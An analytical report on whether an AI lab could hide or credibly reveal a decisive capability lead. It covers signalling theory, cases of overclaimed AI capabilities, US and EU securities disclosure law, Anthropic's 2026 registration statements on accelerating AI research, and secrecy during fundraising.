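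Outsiders can measure these delays only after a lab announces a model or someone leaks it, so their measurements would not include a lead that was still hidden.

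## The view that announcements are too unreliable to reveal a lead

A lab with a decisive lead might not need to hide it. Every lab gains from sounding ahead, so readers could mistake a true claim of an unbeatable lead on a company blog for marketing. In September 2026 OpenAI credited its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Anthropic and Google had also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Few customers or investors could have told from these announcements which company was furthest ahead, or by how much.

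People who take this view agree that commercial pressure keeps labs talking, but doubt that outsiders learn much from what labs say. Unraveling depends on credible proof. If labs can exaggerate and outsiders know it, a strong lab's true claims sound like a weak lab's exaggerations, so investors have little reason to pay more for the strong lab.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and listeners cannot check it. The claim "our most capable model yet" comes close to cheap talk, since any lab can make it.

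A costly signal is one that would be too expensive to send falsely. It has to cost more for a lab whose claim is untrue, as Grossman's warranties do. A lavish launch event doesn't qualify, because it costs a weak lab as much as a strong one. Suppose a reputation for being ahead is worth $5 billion to a lab, and the lab offers a refund for every task its model fails. On $10 billion of sales, a lab whose model completes 95% of tasks pays back $500 million, while a lab whose model completes 40% pays back $6 billion and so loses money by making the offer. Publicly checkable claims work in a similar way, since a false one is likely to embarrass the lab before it brings in much money.

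Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little cheap talk is worth. Suppose outsiders think a given lab has a 2% chance of holding a decisive lead. Labs that have one claim it 90% of the time, and 30% of the rest make claims that sound the same. The chance that a lab making the claim really has a lead is then

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30) ≈ 0.06.

Among 1,000 such labs, 18 of the 20 real leaders would claim a lead, and so would 294 of the other 980. A listener who dismissed all 312 claims would be right 94% of the time but would miss the 18 real leaders.

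The claim triples the probability, from 2% to 6%, but few governments or rivals would take drastic action on a 6% chance. The probability depends mostly on how many labs can make the claim falsely. If all real leaders made the claim, instead of 90%, it would still be about 6%. If only 1% of the other labs could make the claim, it would be about 65%.

Secrecy makes announcements even less informative. If real leaders mostly wanted to hide their lead, and only 20% of them claimed one, a claim would lower the probability that a lab was ahead from 2% to about 1.3%, making it weak evidence that the lab was not ahead.

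### How overclaims came out

These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how often labs overclaim, either by saying a system can do more than it can or by staging demonstrations that make it look more capable than it is. The known cases do show how overclaims happen and how long they last.

In December 2023 Google promoted its Gemini models with a video in which the model appeared to respond to speech in real time. Android Authority reported that, according to a Google spokesperson, the company had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. Google vice president Sissie Hsiao called the video "completely real" but acknowledged that the company had shortened parts of it (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Gemini had produced the answers, so the video misled viewers mainly about the model's speed and how people had to prompt it. This became public within days, partly because Google's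 own developer blog explained how the company had made the video.

A claim can also become exaggerated as people repeat it. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and most of the posts disappeared, according to The Decoder.

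Overclaims last longer when only the company can see how its product works. Presto Automation sold a voice system to drive-through restaurants and told investors that it eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), workers in countries including the Philippines and India had to enter every order taken by the first version of Presto's own technology, and about 70% of orders in a later version. One executive complained internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto had reported that over 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff.

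Presto had been making misleading statements since November 2021 but corrected them only in late 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* then drew on Presto's own filings to report the human involvement. According to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025), the SEC ordered Presto in January 2025 to stop such violations but imposed no fine, citing the company's poor finances and cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

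The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, is similar but unproven. Saniger raised more than $40 million and told investors that AI completed users' purchases automatically. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors made the purchases by hand (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC brought a parallel civil case over statements made between 2019 and 2022 (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

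Prosecutors also allege that Saniger restricted access to the automation figures and told people the figures were a trade secret. A lab with a real lead would give the same explanation for keeping its methods private, so an investor who accepts it from one company has little basis for rejecting it from another.

Promises about future products are harder to judge, because a company can miss a deadline it honestly expected to meet. Apple previewed two upgrades to its voice assistant, Siri, in June 2024 and promoted them when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. It delayed them in March 2025 and pulled its ads, as Tsai (2026) recounts in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*. Apple was still working on them in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026).

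Shareholders sued Apple, and one complaint, filed by the law firm Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann (2025), alleges that the company's promises helped inflate its share price. Apple says there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, 9to5Mac reported. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the shareholders' claims, and both sides have finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, a firm representing the shareholders. In a separate case brought by iPhone buyers, a judge approved a $250 million settlement in July, Miller (2026) reported.

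OpenAI's withdrawal of three mathematics manuscripts looks more like an honest mistake. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of them (0.4%) because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, a figure it could have left out to make the results look better. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the manuscripts fell into 372 groups. If each group covers one problem, the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

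In the three cases involving frontier labs, the correction came within days. Outsiders could check the mathematics, and Google had explained its video. Presto's customers and investors could not see who was entering the orders, so the misleading statements went uncorrected for about two years. A claim about an internal model is more like Presto's, since outsiders see only what the lab chooses to show. But these cases include only overclaims that were eventually exposed, so they may make correction look faster and more certain than it is.

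### True claims taken for hype

Exaggeration also leads people to doubt true claims. When announcing the charges against Saniger, Acting US Attorney Matthew Podolsky said that this kind of deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs".

The Erdős mistake in October 2025 had a similar effect. Days later, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) called it the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "ever fuzzier". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly the same distance apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that outside mathematicians had verified the proof, and that Timothy Gowers of Cambridge thought no earlier AI proof had come close to its standard. Bloom, who had corrected the false claim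 in October, also commented on the proof. It came within seven months of the mistake, which had therefore not been a sign of stalled progress.

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview also drew commercial explanations, two of which Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. Paulo Shakarian, an AI researcher at Syracuse University, thought the restricted release was good brand-building and would appeal to companies' security chiefs. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity startup, shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but suspected that the company also lacked the computing power to offer the model widely.

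Whaling's suspicion matters because a lab that withholds its best model normally gives up revenue, so its warning deserves more trust than a boast. The lab gives up much less if it couldn't have served many customers anyway. Anthropic did promise to cover the first $100 million of participants' costs, but this was small next to its annualized revenue of $30 billion.

Neither Shakarian nor Whaling called the warning false. The harshest response came in September, after an Anthropic researcher quit with a warning about the risks of AI. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered a spoof list of risk factors for the labs' share offerings, including the possible collapse of civilization. The list is satire, so it is poor evidence of what investors believe. These reactions show that commentators look for a business motive behind a warning, but they don't show that well-informed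 people ignored warnings. About 40 organizations, including Microsoft and Cisco, had access to Mythos Preview and could judge it for themselves.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

The main reply to this view is that some kinds of evidence are much more reliable than others. A mathematical proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, doesn't require readers to trust the company that produced it.

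Readers do have to check that the theorem Lean verified is the one the company announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code. A newer example is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof, but the accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré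 claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

Checking can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena blogger could not compile it until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores. And Lean cannot be used to determine who deserves credit for an idea, which was the subject of the August dispute covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

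Results on outside tests are also hard to fake if the lab cannot choose the questions. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level problems with their models. Mathematicians had picked the problems because they were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

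Paid use is a third check. Customers who pay for a model every month can leave if it disappoints them, so their continued payment shows that the service is useful. It does not always show that AI is providing the service, since Presto had paying customers while people entered the orders. But a frontier lab could hardly use hidden workers to answer millions of requests within seconds.

The table ranks these kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgment, and the middle rows are the most debatable.

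| Evidence | What faking it would take | What it leaves open when genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' posts and promises | Writing a sentence | Nearly everything |
| Demonstrations staged by the company | Editing, and some bad press if it comes out | Speed, reliability and human help |
| The lab's own test scores | Inventing or selecting figures that staff could contradict | Performance on other tasks |
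| Statements to investors | Risking fraud charges, perhaps years later | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Tests set by outsiders | Getting the questions early, or secretly using people | Models that the lab did not enter |
| Paid use on a large scale | Satisfying customers who are free to leave | Models that the lab does not sell |
| Machine-checked proofs | Getting a false proof past a checker that others can run | Cost, human help and what rivals can do |

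Statements to investors are more reliable than a lab's own scores because misleading investors carries legal penalties, although Presto's case suggests that these penalties may not deter a company with little money. Published scores are also less reliable when labs can game the rankings.

Evidence that is hard to fake can still fail to reveal a lead, because honest labs with smaller achievements can produce the same evidence. In the Bayes example, 30% of labs without a decisive lead made the same claim as the leaders, and the calculation is the same whether or not they were lying. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten Lean-checked results from Astra. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that a publicly available Claude model had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. The proofs were sound, but they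 were weaker evidence of a lead than they had seemed.

These checks stop a weak lab from passing as a strong one, but they don't prevent a strong lab from understating its abilities. So the view underestimates how well outsiders can recognize a real achievement, but it is more convincing when it doubts that they can tell how far ahead the lab is. To judge the size of the lead, they would need the lab to show something that its closest rivals had tried and failed to match.

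### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to eight points.

1. Whether securities law makes a company reveal a capability gain. If it only forbids misleading statements, a lab may be able to stay quiet legally.
2. Whether a lab can raise money without showing what it has.
3. Whether customers and benchmark rankings force labs to show their best models, or whether good second-best models are enough to keep buyers.
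4. Whether a lab can hire and keep researchers without letting knowledge out.
5. How long labs have held models back, and how outsiders found out. Long gaps that ended only through leaks would favor people who think a lead can be hidden.
6. Whether firms in other industries, such as the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, have kept a profitable edge secret for years, and whether a lab could copy them.
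7. Whether a lab could profit from its lead by using it only in-house. If it could not, it would have to sell something that reveals the lead.
8. Whether compute, energy and hiring records would give a lead away. If they would, outsiders could learn of one without believing any announcement, or hearing one.

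## Does securities law make a company reveal a capability gain?

US securities law mostly lets a company keep quiet about a capability gain. It doesn't impose a general duty to publish important news, but it does punish companies that mislead investors and require specific disclosures at certain times. These rules apply to a lab whenever it sells shares, buys them back, or talks about its models.

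### When a gain is material

Most of the rules apply only to material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case in which a shareholder complained that managers had left facts out of the papers sent to shareholders before a vote on selling the company. A lower court had treated as material any fact that a shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, because it worried that nervous managers would otherwise bury shareholders in trivia.

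A gain with uncertain consequences is harder to classify as material or immaterial. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had denied three times that it was in merger talks, then announced a merger. Investors who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable it is and how large it would be, compared with everything else the company does.

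Suppose Northgate, the invented lab from earlier, is now listed and worth $300 billion. Its managers think there is a 10% chance that their new internal model will give the company a lead its rivals can't close, which would add $600 billion to its value. The probability times the magnitude is $60 billion, a fifth of the company's current value, and most judges would surely call that material. If the chance were only 1%, the figure would be $6 billion, or 2%, and lawyers could argue it either way because the Court gave no cutoff.

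If the same model belonged to a parent company worth $4 trillion, roughly the scale of Alphabet, the $60 billion would be only 1.5% of the total, and the parent might have nothing material to report. Gains that would be major news at a smaller lab could therefore raise no question of securities law at Google DeepMind. This argument weakens as the gain grows. A decisive lead would probably be worth more to a company with Alphabet's customers and data centers than to Northgate, and a 10% chance of adding $4 trillion would be material even to a company of Alphabet's size.

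The company's side in *Basic* argued for treating early merger talks as immaterial, partly because bidders need secrecy. The Court also rejected that reasoning, saying that a good reason for secrecy doesn't make a fact any less important to investors. A lab therefore cannot call its lead immaterial on the ground that rivals would exploit the news, and has to rely on its right to say nothing.

### The right to say nothing

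A company's right to stay silent is broad. The Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Basic v. Levinson* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" amounts to silence. The company in that case was sued because it had publicly denied being in merger talks.

The closest precedent for concealing a capability gain is a 1968 federal appeals court ruling about a mineral discovery. In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into an unusually rich deposit of copper, zinc and silver near Timmins, Ontario. It told its exploration crew to keep quiet, spent the winter buying the surrounding land from owners who did not know what was under it, and announced the discovery the following April. The court held that the timing of the announcement was a matter for the managers' business judgment, since the delay had served a valuable corporate purpose.

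The court did object to insiders who had bought shares before the announcement. The shares traded at about $17 when drilling began and at about $58 one month after the news. The company had also issued a press release playing down rumors of a big find four days before confirming them, and a lower court later ruled the release misleading. On this precedent, a lab could keep a breakthrough quiet while it signed up scarce computing power, much as Texas Gulf kept its find quiet while it acquired land.

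*Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) gave companies more legal protection when they stay silent. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage tanks that held a lot of high-sulfur fuel oil, but it did not discuss with investors a United Nations agency's rule that would sharply cut the sulfur allowed in ships' fuel. When it announced a fall in storage contracts in 2018, its shares lost about 41%. The investment firm Moab Partners sued, arguing that an SEC rule had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue for a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information.

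Investors can sue over a half-truth, an accurate statement that leaves out something critical. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules against a company that says nothing, but it would first have to find out that there was something to disclose.

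This makes talking riskier than silence. If an analyst asks Northgate's chief executive whether the company has anything much better in-house, she can safely say "We don't discuss unreleased models", especially if she has always given that answer. "We're making steady progress" is probably too vague to sue over. "Customers get our best model within weeks" would be false. "Our next model is a solid improvement" is harder to judge, because it is a half-truth if she knows that the model has taken over most of the company's research. Labs give interviews, publish scores and post about their models almost daily, so one with a lead to hide would have many chances to slip up.

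### When a company has to speak

A company's duty to disclose is heaviest when it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact it was required to include. They can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie* that leaving out a required fact counts even if the omission makes no other statement misleading.

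Section 11 caps damages at the offering price, but they can still be very large. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, the company offered about 801 million shares and some existing shareholders offered others, for a total of 825 million. At $70 to $78 each, those shares were worth about $58 billion to $64 billion.

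Section 11 compensates buyers for a fall in value. If a company omits that its model is far better than anyone knew, its shares should rise when the news comes out, and the buyers have lost nothing. Section 11 therefore gives a lab a strong reason to reveal the dangers of a capability gain but very little reason to reveal the gain itself.

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what filings must contain, also focuses on bad news, since it requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. Companies usually describe these risks as things that "may" happen, and they can be liable if one already has. Alphabet discovered in 2018 that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed users' data, but said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet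 later settled for $350 million.

Item 303, the rule at issue in *Macquarie*, requires managers to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income, whether favorable or unfavorable. A much better model that goes on sale next quarter could easily qualify. A model that a lab uses only to build its successor might bring in nothing for a year or more, so managers could more plausibly say that they didn't yet know how it would affect revenue.

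Listed companies report every quarter, and between reports they must file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, including major contracts, executive departures and changes of auditor. Making a discovery is not on the list, but a material cybersecurity incident is. If spies stole Northgate's model, as China steals Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, the company might therefore have to report the theft of a model whose existence it had lawfully kept secret. The US attorney general can postpone such a report on national security grounds.

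Companies could also be allowed to report less often. In September 2025 SEC chair Paul Atkins backed letting them report every six months instead of every three. If AI had doubled the pace of a lab's research, the lab would make what used to be a year of progress in the six months between reports.

Stock exchange rules come closest to a general duty to disclose. Nasdaq, which lists Alphabet and now Anthropic, tells companies to publish material information promptly, and its guidance mentions new products and discoveries. It also lets a company wait if it can keep the information confidential and publishing it would damage legitimate business aims. A lab protecting its lead from rivals would claim this exception. Courts have generally not let investors sue over exchange rules, so the main risk to the lab is that Nasdaq will ask questions when rumors spread or the share price moves unusually.

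Under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), in force since 2000, a listed lab that gives material information to analysts or shareholders must also give it to the public at the same time, or promptly afterward if the disclosure was unintentional. The rule exempts people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, and it does not cover ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers or governments. Northgate could therefore brief the White House, or let an outside evaluator test its model, without telling the market.

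A lab's shareholders can also be its business partners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's nonvoting Class N shares as mainly strategic business partners. A lab could show such a partner its best internal model under a confidentiality agreement, but the partner would then have trouble trading the lab's shares.

### Trading on the secret

Insiders who know something material must disclose it or abstain from trading, and courts apply the same rule to a company that trades in its own shares. The rule blocks the simplest way for owners to profit from a hidden lead, which is to buy shares before the news is public.

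Suppose the market values Northgate at $300 billion, but its secret model makes it worth $900 billion. If Northgate spends $30 billion buying back a tenth of its shares, the sellers give up shares worth $90 billion. The remaining owners then hold all of a company worth $870 billion, whereas their nine-tenths had been worth $810 billion. They gain $60 billion at the expense of sellers who didn't know about the model, and those sellers would have a strong case for fraud.

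A company can lawfully keep the secret by stopping its buyback, but outsiders might notice. Alphabet spent about $62 billion on its own shares in 2024, so a sudden halt would prompt questions, although it could plausibly point to heavy spending on data centers. A company can instead keep buying under a trading plan, but it gets the plan's full legal protection only if it set the plan up before learning the secret.

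Trading by staff is a more awkward problem. Many researchers hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, and anyone who knows about the model has inside information. Selling before good news mostly hurts the seller, but company lawyers would normally still bar them from trading, in case the news turned out to hurt the share price or somebody bought instead. Employees can also trade through preset plans, with a waiting period of 30 days for ordinary staff and at least 90 for senior executives. If a secret lasted a year, dozens of researchers might be unable to sell shares to buy a house, and their colleagues would wonder why. The company could hide who knew by barring all staff from trading, but then everyone would know that something was going on.

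### Labs that are still private

OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't file quarterly or annual reports. But Rule 10b-5 covers any purchase or sale of shares, including shares in private companies. If a private lab sold new shares while hiding a breakthrough, its investors would have little to complain about, because they would have paid less than the shares were worth. Buying shares back from staff while hiding a breakthrough would be much riskier for the lab, because the staff would be paid too little.

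In 2011 the SEC accused Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin treatments, of buying shares from employees at around $16,500 each or less without telling them about takeover interest that implied a much higher value. GlaxoSmithKline had bought the company in 2009 for more than $68,000 a share. A former employee who sued separately won a jury verdict. An AI lab could expect the same kind of case if it bought shares from departing researchers at last year's valuation while its managers knew about a model that made the company worth several times as much.

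Under the SEC's Rule 701, a private company that grants staff more than $10 million of shares in 12 months must also give them financial statements and a description of the risks. Google broke an earlier version of this rule before it went public, issuing more than $80 million of stock options without the required disclosures. In its 2005 settlement with Google, the SEC found that the company had been concerned that the information would leak to competitors. Google put secrecy ahead of a disclosure rule, and the settlement imposed little more than an order not to do it again. However, Google hid its finances, and a lab could follow Rule 701 fully while describing its internal models only in the vaguest terms.

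Much of the process of going public is also private. A company can submit its registration statement to the SEC confidentially and publish it as late as 15 days before it starts pitching to investors. Anthropic kept its statement confidential for 147 days, from June 1 to October 26, 2026.

A company preparing an offering also may not promote its shares outside the official documents. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft under Rule 135, which allows a short notice of the basic facts. A company can still make its usual product announcements, but a lab about to list has a legal reason not to publicize an unreleased model, so outsiders can infer little from its silence.

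### The European rule

In the European Union, by contrast, Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible", whether or not it is selling shares or has a report due. Inside information means precise, unpublished facts that would probably affect the share price significantly. The capabilities of Northgate's internal model might well meet that definition on the day its managers understood them.

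The company may delay disclosure if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and, since June 5, 2026, the information does not contradict its latest public statements on the same matter. If a sufficiently accurate rumor circulates, the company must end the delay and disclose. Once it publishes the information, it must notify its regulator of the delay.

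In its 2016 guidance, the EU's markets regulator gives the example of a company that could justify delaying disclosure of an invention because disclosure would endanger its intellectual property. A lab protecting a new training method would easily fit this example. Under a change from June 2026, companies have to disclose only the final event in a drawn-out process, not the steps along the way. A lab could argue that an internal model is only a step toward a finished product. That argument would be weaker if the lab never meant to sell the model and was already getting most of the model's value.

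In practice, the European rule might not make a company disclose a decisive lead much sooner than US law would. Managers would have to decide on a particular day that they had a reason to wait, and keep a record of that decision, which would help anyone who later investigated them. The rule would not apply to a lab listed only on Nasdaq.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share offering is the best test so far, because the company had to describe its risks to investors while it was making and revising a judgment about its internal progress. The judgment concerned a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have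 at the baseline rate. AI must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress.

Zinner also compared three versions of the relevant risk factor. In between, METR released its own assessment of Anthropic's progress.

| Date (2026) | Document | What it said about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI research is speeding up, but by less than a factor of two |
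| October 26 | Original registration statement | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | Amendment No. 1 | It has failed to notice one in the past, and may soon meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | Progress is about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met the threshold |
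| November 10 | Amendment No. 2 | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by what it expects |

Anthropic first warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later, it wrote in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. The amendment also said that, judging from internal estimates and expectations for future models, Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company added that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It also said that it was considering changes to its policy to keep humans in control of frontier model development, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic Flags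 RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*.

A careful lawyer would make the first change after the Alphabet case, because a company shouldn't warn that a failure might happen when it already has. Anthropic has not said why it made the change, and there are other possible reasons. METR, an outside evaluator, was due to publish its assessment three days later, and a prospectus that disclosed less would have looked evasive. SEC staff may also have asked for the change. The SEC releases its letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so any letters to Anthropic should appear from mid-December.

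Amendment No. 2 is better evidence that the law led Anthropic to disclose something new. In it, Anthropic announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner searched the company's newsroom and policy page for a separate announcement and found none, so anyone who relied on those usual channels would have missed the news.

Anthropic also deleted the sentence about not having designated any current model. The sentence may still have been literally true, since the new determination rested on future models and the company's overall rate of progress. But it was a half-truth that would have misled an investor who didn't know about the determination. Deleting it was sensible given the possible liability under Section 11.

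Investors still learned little about the models. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw much more. Its main estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic thus openly gave proprietary cost as its reason for withholding evidence in the same month that it was selling shares.

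Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on wording. In the public version, the company said the acceleration was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have assumed a lower number.

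In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. So this looks more like a close call reported in a flattering way than a concealed lead.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) probably disclosed more about internal models than securities law required. Its contents page lists a section on how the company covers unreleased models, and refers to one model only as "Model 2". Anthropic publishes these reports under its own policy, and AI safety laws now also require some reporting.

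### How far the case generalizes

Other labs might have had less to disclose. Anthropic had a determination to report because its own policy set a threshold. A lab with no such policy could have seen the same acceleration without having to decide whether it had met one. It might still have had to describe the risk, but saying that AI is speeding up its research commits a company to much less than saying it has met its threshold.

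It also isn't clear that Anthropic wanted to hide this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic warning that it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve it. To an investor who accepted this, meeting the threshold was good news that came with a safety warning. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) points out that skeptics could dismiss the passage as publicity, because a prospectus is partly a sales document. The case shows that a company will disclose an acceleration when the law favors disclosure and investors might reward it, but a company that feared nationalization would have much more to lose by disclosing one.

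SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave investors a much shorter account of its risks than Anthropic did. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, or about 15%, and 93 of 335 pages in Anthropic's, or about 28%. Page counts can't show which company was more open about its internal models. But the difference fits the logic of *Basic*, since SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to describe, and a capability gain at xAI would matter less to SpaceX as a whole than the same gain would to Anthropic.

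Timing also helped bring the news out. A registration statement has to be accurate when it takes effect, so a determination made on November 10 could not easily wait. If Anthropic had reached the same conclusion a few weeks after listing, it would not have had to revisit its risk factors until its annual report, due at the end of March 2027, more than four months after its shares began trading.

### What a lab could lawfully hide

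A listed lab could keep most details of a decisive lead secret without breaking securities law. However, it could not buy back shares at a price that didn't reflect the lead, or let insiders trade on what they knew. If it sold new shares, it would have to describe the risks that came with the lead. Any statement it made about its progress would have to be complete enough not to mislead. Between share sales, it could choose whether to mention the model at all. Even in required filings, it could keep its methods, test results and most in-house uses private.

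A lab that expected its lead to last might also think it worthwhile to break the rules. Presto's misleading statements stood for about two years before it corrected them, and Alphabet paid its settlement roughly six years after it found the Google+ bug. A few billion dollars in damages several years later would be a serious loss to most companies, but a lab that expected to be out of its rivals' reach by then might treat it as an ordinary expense.

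## Can a lab raise money without showing what it has?

A lab with fast-growing sales can probably raise money without revealing its unreleased models, because investors can value it from revenue, customer numbers and forecasts. A lab without sales usually has to rely on its founders' reputations, but the sums raised that way have been small compared with what a frontier lab spends in a year.

### Who sees what in a funding round

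A funding round usually starts with a pitch deck, a short set of slides about the company's plans. The founders show it to many more investors than end up investing, and venture investors rarely sign confidentiality agreements this early. Those who stay interested sign one before getting access to a data room, an online folder of accounts, contracts, forecasts and legal papers. Their analysts, lawyers and accountants also read these documents. A few of the largest investors may also see a private demonstration.

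Anthropic's $65 billion raise in May 2026 gives a rough idea of how many people might learn a lab's secrets during fundraising. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, lists four lead investors and three memory-chip makers. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of six co-leads, names many more participants, so at least 20 firms took part. If ten people from each firm read the data room, 200 people saw it. At the 1% leak rate used earlier, its contents would have about a 13% chance of staying secret. But if only two people from each of the four lead firms saw a demonstration of the lab's best model, the model would have about a 92% chance of staying secret. So a lab could expect its finances to leak and still keep its best model secret.

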